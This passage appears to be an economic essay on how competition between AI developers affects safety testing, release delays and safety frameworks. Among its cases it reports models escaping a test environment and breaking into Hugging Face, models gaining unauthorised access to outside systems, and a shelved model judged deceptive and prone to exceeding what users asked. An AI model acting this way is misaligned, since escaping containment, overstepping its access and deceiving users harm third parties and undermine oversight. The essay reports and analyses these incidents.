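with *L* measured in multiples of the profit from one period. Suppose a safe model earns the monopolist $1 billion a period and gives customers another $4 billion in benefits, while an unsafe one does $100 billion of harm. Tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models. Society would want testing whenever the risk is above 5.9 percent. A monopolist that would have to pay for only $5 billion of the harm skips testing at any risk up to 20 percent, even though no rival is pressing it.

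The case for a secure leader therefore depends on who runs it. If its managers want to spend more on safety than profit requires, market power lets them do so, and the threat of entry takes that ability away. If they don't, a secure position may only raise margins.

### What shared rules and liability change

Liability raises *L*. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist makes the right choice if it pays the same share of the total harm as its profit makes up of the combined benefits to itself and its customers. In the example that share is a fifth, so it would pay $20 billion of the $100 billion harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but collect only part of the benefits. A developer can't pay more than it has, so liability gives weak protection against the largest disasters unless insurers or investors cover the rest.

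Liability may not be enough to make a developer test its model when it has a rival. Suppose a safe model earns $1 billion a period, there is a 10 percent risk that it is unsafe, an accident costs the developer $10 billion, and tests are perfect. A monopolist expects $900 million if it tests first and releases in the second period, and $800 million over both periods if it releases at once, so it tests. If there are two developers and both test, they split the market equally in the second period. A developer that releases first expects to lose $100 million in the first period, but if it keeps 70 percent of the market when its rival arrives, its share is 20 percentage points higher than if both had tested. With an 85 percent chance that both models are safe, the extra share is worth about $170 million, so the developer skips testing.

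Here easier switching makes the market safer. Choi and colleagues list switching costs among the sources of the first developer's advantage. If customers could switch so freely that the first developer kept only 55 percent of the market, skipping tests would gain it about $40 million in the second period, too little to cover the $100 million loss. Rapid turnover increases what a developer loses by waiting, but it also reduces what a developer gains by rushing, because rivals can quickly erase its lead. Choi and colleagues also find cases where developers release too late because each hopes to learn from its rival's experience.

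A rule that makes every developer wait reduces the market share each one loses by delaying. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors joined it, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, if all closed developers stopped improving their models, each would lose share only to open-weight developers, at 0.53 log points a year. A closed developer would then lose about 6 percent of its share in six weeks, instead of 21 percent. But if open-weight models close the gap by as much again as they did between early 2024 and May 2026, that loss would double to about 12 percent. A pause limited to closed developers would therefore become harder to maintain as open-weight entrants improved.

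Safety rules can also make entry harder. If every release needed $50 million of testing, an entrant expecting to sell 200 trillion tokens a year would need about 42 cents more per million tokens to break even, using the earlier formula with *M* at 0.6. An entrant expecting to sell 1,000 trillion would need about 8 cents more. In either case, incumbents could raise their prices by that amount without attracting the entrant. A rule whose cost grew with a developer's sales would protect incumbents less, though a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

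### Telling the two views apart

If competition shortens testing, a developer should test for longer when it has a large lead and cut testing when a rival catches up. If testing is short because developers don't pay for harm to third parties, testing for such harm should be brief regardless of the lead. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by comparing models that the same developer released when its lead was larger and smaller. The models would have to be about equally dangerous, since a developer far ahead may test for longer simply because its model can do more damage. Developers would also have to supply the dates their models were ready, because researchers can usually see only when a model goes on sale.

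Over six weeks, a frontier version lost about 38 percent of its share in programming but only 13 percent in role-play. If turnover drives how long developers test, they would hurry testing more for models they sell mainly to programmers. Programming and role-play carry different risks, though, so comparing them works best for tests that every model needs, such as whether it follows its operator's instructions.

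Budgets may be better evidence than dates. If competition has been holding down a developer's spending on tests for misuse and loss of control, that spending should rise when its margins widen because a rival has stumbled. If only its profit or its spending on capability rises, the developer had the means to be safer but no reason to use them. A minimum testing requirement for every developer would provide similar evidence. Developers that had wanted to test more but feared losing customers would often exceed the minimum once their rivals also had to wait, while those with no reason of their own to test would do only what was required.

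## How AI companies have behaved under competitive pressure

Most leading AI developers publish rules for testing, delaying or withholding dangerous models. If competition weakens safety, these rules should loosen as rivals catch up, and some developers have tied their precautions to what rivals do. But between August and November 2026, during and just after a price war, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold.

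### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each level of danger requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

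A rival's behaviour is the stated trigger for this clause, but the clause could still protect safety by discouraging rivals from dropping their safeguards, much as a shop's promise to match any lower price discourages rivals from cutting prices. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million per release on safeguards. A developer that drops them alone saves that $100 million and wins $300 million of business from the other, but adds $150 million to its own expected accident costs, for a net gain of $250 million. If its rival would match it at once, it would win no business and end up $50 million worse off, so neither developer drops its safeguards.

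The threat works only if the response is quick, and OpenAI's conditions take time to meet. The threat also fails if developers pay for little of the harm they cause. If the extra accident cost in the example were $50 million, each developer would gain $50 million when both dropped their safeguards, and once one dropped them, the others would too.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contains a milder condition, under which the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

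In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the February 2026 version removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead (Perrigo, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

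According to Perrigo, Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It will delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This resembles the race models in which only a developer with a lead can take the time to be careful. When the lead changes hands every few months, the promise to delay applies only some of the time, and it gives Anthropic no reason to slow down when it is level with its rivals.

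According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic made the same argument later in the year, saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers similarly wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development.

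OpenAI gave a different reason when it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. OpenAI was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, which would become the first model it rated Critical, the framework's highest level, for cybersecurity. A developer may have good reasons to rewrite its rules while testing the first model to reach their limit, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes improve the rules or just accommodate the model.

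### Less time for testing

Reports of shortened testing come mainly from people inside or close to OpenAI. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, April 2025) that staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

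Criddle's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and in its April 2025 framework it attributed its greater use of automated tests to frequent model updates. Both explanations could be true, since competition is one reason updates are frequent. Automated tests can do in hours what took a person weeks, but they only check for dangers that someone has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester described dangers that people found by exploring.

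These reports are weaker evidence than a company's own records. Unhappy employees are the most likely to talk to journalists, and neither report compares similarly dangerous models that faced different numbers of rivals.

### Models held back

The table lists five cases in which a developer delayed or withdrew a model and gave safety as the reason.

| Developer and model | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
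| OpenAI, open-weight model (2025) | Postponed on July 11, 2025 for more safety tests | Released 25 days later |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Slowed on August 7, 2026 because of its hacking ability | Released 27 days later |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September 2026, before a planned October release | Never released, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic, next generation of models | Delayed pretraining in November 2026 | Due to start in January, at least six weeks late |
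| Anthropic, new frontier models | Paused general release in autumn 2026 | Paused until its misuse filters improve |

OpenAI delayed releasing an open-source model over safety concerns, even though its rival Moonshot had released a strong open-weight model the same week. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, explained that no one can take back a model's weights after their release, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

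The cases from 2026 followed a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, because the company had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay was the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

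Besides the delay, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing. At that rate, monitoring $10 billion of OpenAI's computing would cost $2 billion, which a less careful rival could spend on training.

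OpenAI paused while Anthropic, its closest rival, carried on. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Race models predict that a developer in OpenAI's position would be reluctant to slow down. But the delay to Astra lasted at most 27 days, and customers were moving to OpenAI at the time, so pausing was less of a competitive risk.

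OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a finished product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults make a coding agent worse for paying customers, so OpenAI might have shelved the model for commercial reasons alone. GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, and its replacement arrived about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra would have.

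### What Anthropic's delay cost

On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, a separate decision that some headlines merged with the delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the delays "costly", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, which would give the company time to improve alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions and values) and protect the model from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks substantial in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months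 apart".

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.

The six-week delay is almost half the lead of about three months that the best closed model had over the best open-weight one in early December. Anthropic would have lost that much only if its progress had stopped entirely, and it did not. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, and the computers reserved for pretraining can do other work. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

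If that estimate is roughly right, the delay did little for safety and was only a small sacrifice for Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that a company will make large sacrifices under competitive pressure. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Answering that would require seeing Anthropic's internal schedule. The pause in general release is probably more expensive, because finished models that customers would pay for are losing value while they remain unreleased.

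Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept doing this throughout, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same forecasting group to estimate that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, thinks the offer is far too small and compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

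### What Anthropic told investors

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it even if its rivals did not, but says that other measures to slow AI development would need to cover the whole industry. He thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. In the filing, Anthropic also ties its ability to compete to using its models to speed up its own research, an activity Amodei now wants the law to limit.

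Within weeks of filing in late October, Anthropic delayed its own training by six weeks without waiting for anyone else to do the same. It may have been more willing to act alone than it had told investors, or it may have considered the delay too minor to count.

Anthropic has unusual legal room to put safety first. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements permit safety spending that reduces profit, but they don't require any particular amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the company's record mixed because it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does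 not.

### Whether customers reward safety

The best-documented customer reaction was complaints about Claude Fable 5's safety limits and its 30-day data retention. Keeping records lets a developer investigate misuse but creates a privacy risk for the customer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discussed the retention problem in its prospectus, so the company evidently thought it mattered to investors. How much business Anthropic lost over these measures is unknown, because other problems were driving its customers away at the same time.

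Customers did not visibly punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in. Its share of spending on OpenRouter rose relative to Anthropic's over the year to September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan that month because demand for Astra was using up its computing power. This fits the theory that customers care little about harm to outsiders, since the victim was another company. But every major developer reported incidents that summer, so customers worried about safety had no obviously better supplier. They might have bought less AI from every developer, which relative shares can't show.

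In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Ramp's payment records show more American businesses paying Anthropic in July than in May. The three-week absence therefore didn't drive away many paying companies, although they may have moved some of their spending elsewhere. If a voluntary delay has a similar effect, it harms a developer less than the turnover of model versions on OpenRouter suggests.

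Investors seemed to welcome Anthropic's delay. Nolan reports that its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Shareholders may have judged that avoiding an accident or a theft was worth more than six weeks of training. They may also have expected new laws to slow Anthropic's rivals, or reacted to rumours that weekend of a code-breaking breakthrough at the company. One morning's price change in a newly listed share isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

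### Competition for researchers

Competition for staff may reward safety more than competition for customers does. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". His account favors his own company, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise whatever they think their new employer wants praised.

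Several people responsible for safety left OpenAI in 2026, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused in August. Researchers are scarce and can judge safety work that customers never see, so their employers have a reason to do it even if customers wouldn't pay for it. This pressure would probably weaken if progress came to depend more on computers and less on people, as it would if AI took over much of the research.

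### Banks, garages and airlines

Researchers have measured the effect of competition on safety in older industries, where there are many more firms and years of data.

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley studied large American banks after new laws and new rivals had exposed them to more competition. A protected bank's licence is valuable because it brings future profits, which the bank loses if it fails. Suppose a gamble has a 90 percent chance of earning a bank $30 million and a 10 percent chance of ruining it, with government insurance repaying the depositors. The expected gain is $27 million. A bank with future profits worth $400 million has an expected loss of $40 million, so it declines the gamble. If competition halves its future profits, the expected loss drops to $20 million and the bank accepts.

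Keeley compared the market value of each bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with a higher ratio of market to accounting value held more capital against losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Other economists doubt that competition always makes banks riskier. Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that competition also lowers interest rates for borrowers, who are then less likely to default.

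Keeley's result applies to AI to the extent that developers fear losing future profits. Investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to earn far more than they do today, so both have a lot to lose, and by his argument they would take more risks if entrants lowered those expectations. But a failed bank loses its licence, whereas an AI developer whose model harms outsiders may keep its customers, as OpenAI did in 2026.

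Vehicle emissions testing is a closer match for safeguards against misuse, because drivers want their cars to pass and the pollution harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages also used illegal leniency to win business.

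Some AI customers likewise want a model that refuses fewer requests, and outsiders bear much of the risk. The New York result suggests that new developers would set the loosest limits. A researcher could check this by sending identical dangerous requests to new and established developers' models. The main difference is that the state restricted the price of a test, so leniency was one of the few ways a garage could compete, whereas AI developers can cut prices. Many of their business customers also want strict limits on what a model will do in their name.

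In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the profits and accident records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially the smaller ones. Poor management could cause both, but the accidents could not have caused the low profits, because Rose used profits from before the accidents. The accident rate of American airlines kept falling after deregulation increased competition in 1978, because aircraft and training improved.

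Rose's finding matters less for Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, than for a newcomer with a thin margin and no rich backer, which is more like one of the smaller airlines. But airline passengers, who are among the victims of a crash, can stop flying with a dangerous airline, while the victims of a misused AI model often have no dealings with its developer.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What went with less safety | Closest parallel in AI |
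|---|---|---|---|
| Keeley | Large American banks | Lower expected future profits | Developers whose lead entrants could erase |
| Bennett and colleagues | 28 million emissions tests at over 11,000 garages | More competitors nearby | Limits on misuse that customers dislike |
| Rose | 35 airlines, 1957 to 1986 | Lower profits | Small developers without rich backers |

### What would allow a test

The companies' record is too short, and too much else changed at the same time, to measure the effect of competition on safety. The published rules became looser in April 2025 and February 2026. Four of the five delays and withdrawals in the table came after both changes, when competition was at least as strong as before, and the other came between them. But models had also become more dangerous, so a developer that cared about safety just as much as before would have delayed more often. The dates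 are therefore weak evidence that companies can stay cautious under competition.

The companies also faced political pressure. The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June, approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that did not slow down. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and a serious accident before the sale would have been expensive. But investors might have seen a safety delay as weakness, so it is hard to say whether the planned sales encouraged or discouraged slowing down.

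The record is also skewed because a developer has reason to announce a delay but none to announce that it cut testing short. The public therefore learns about rushed releases mainly from leaks.

A better test would compare the number of days each model spent in testing with the number of close rivals its developer had at the time. For each release, a researcher would estimate

ln(testing days) = *a* + *b* × rivals + *k* × danger

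where *a* is a separate constant for each developer and *danger* is the model's score on tests of harmful capabilities. If competition shortens testing, *b* is negative. A close rival could be any developer within five points on Epoch AI's index. By that definition, OpenAI had three in spring 2026: Google, Anthropic and Meta.

Such a study would need many releases. Suppose testing times typically vary by about 0.5 log points for other reasons, and the number of rivals has a standard deviation of one. With 28 frontier releases, the number Zhang and colleagues followed, a researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect only if each extra rival cut testing time by about 23 percent. Detecting a 10 percent cut would take roughly 200 releases. Developers could help by reporting testing times for smaller updates as well as flagship models.

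Outside evaluators could supply the missing dates on which models were ready to test. Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators with such access could also record any tests the company dropped or shortened. To show how customers responded, OpenRouter could publish weekly spending on each developer around the June withdrawal and the July incidents, separating customers who had used only one developer from those who already used several.
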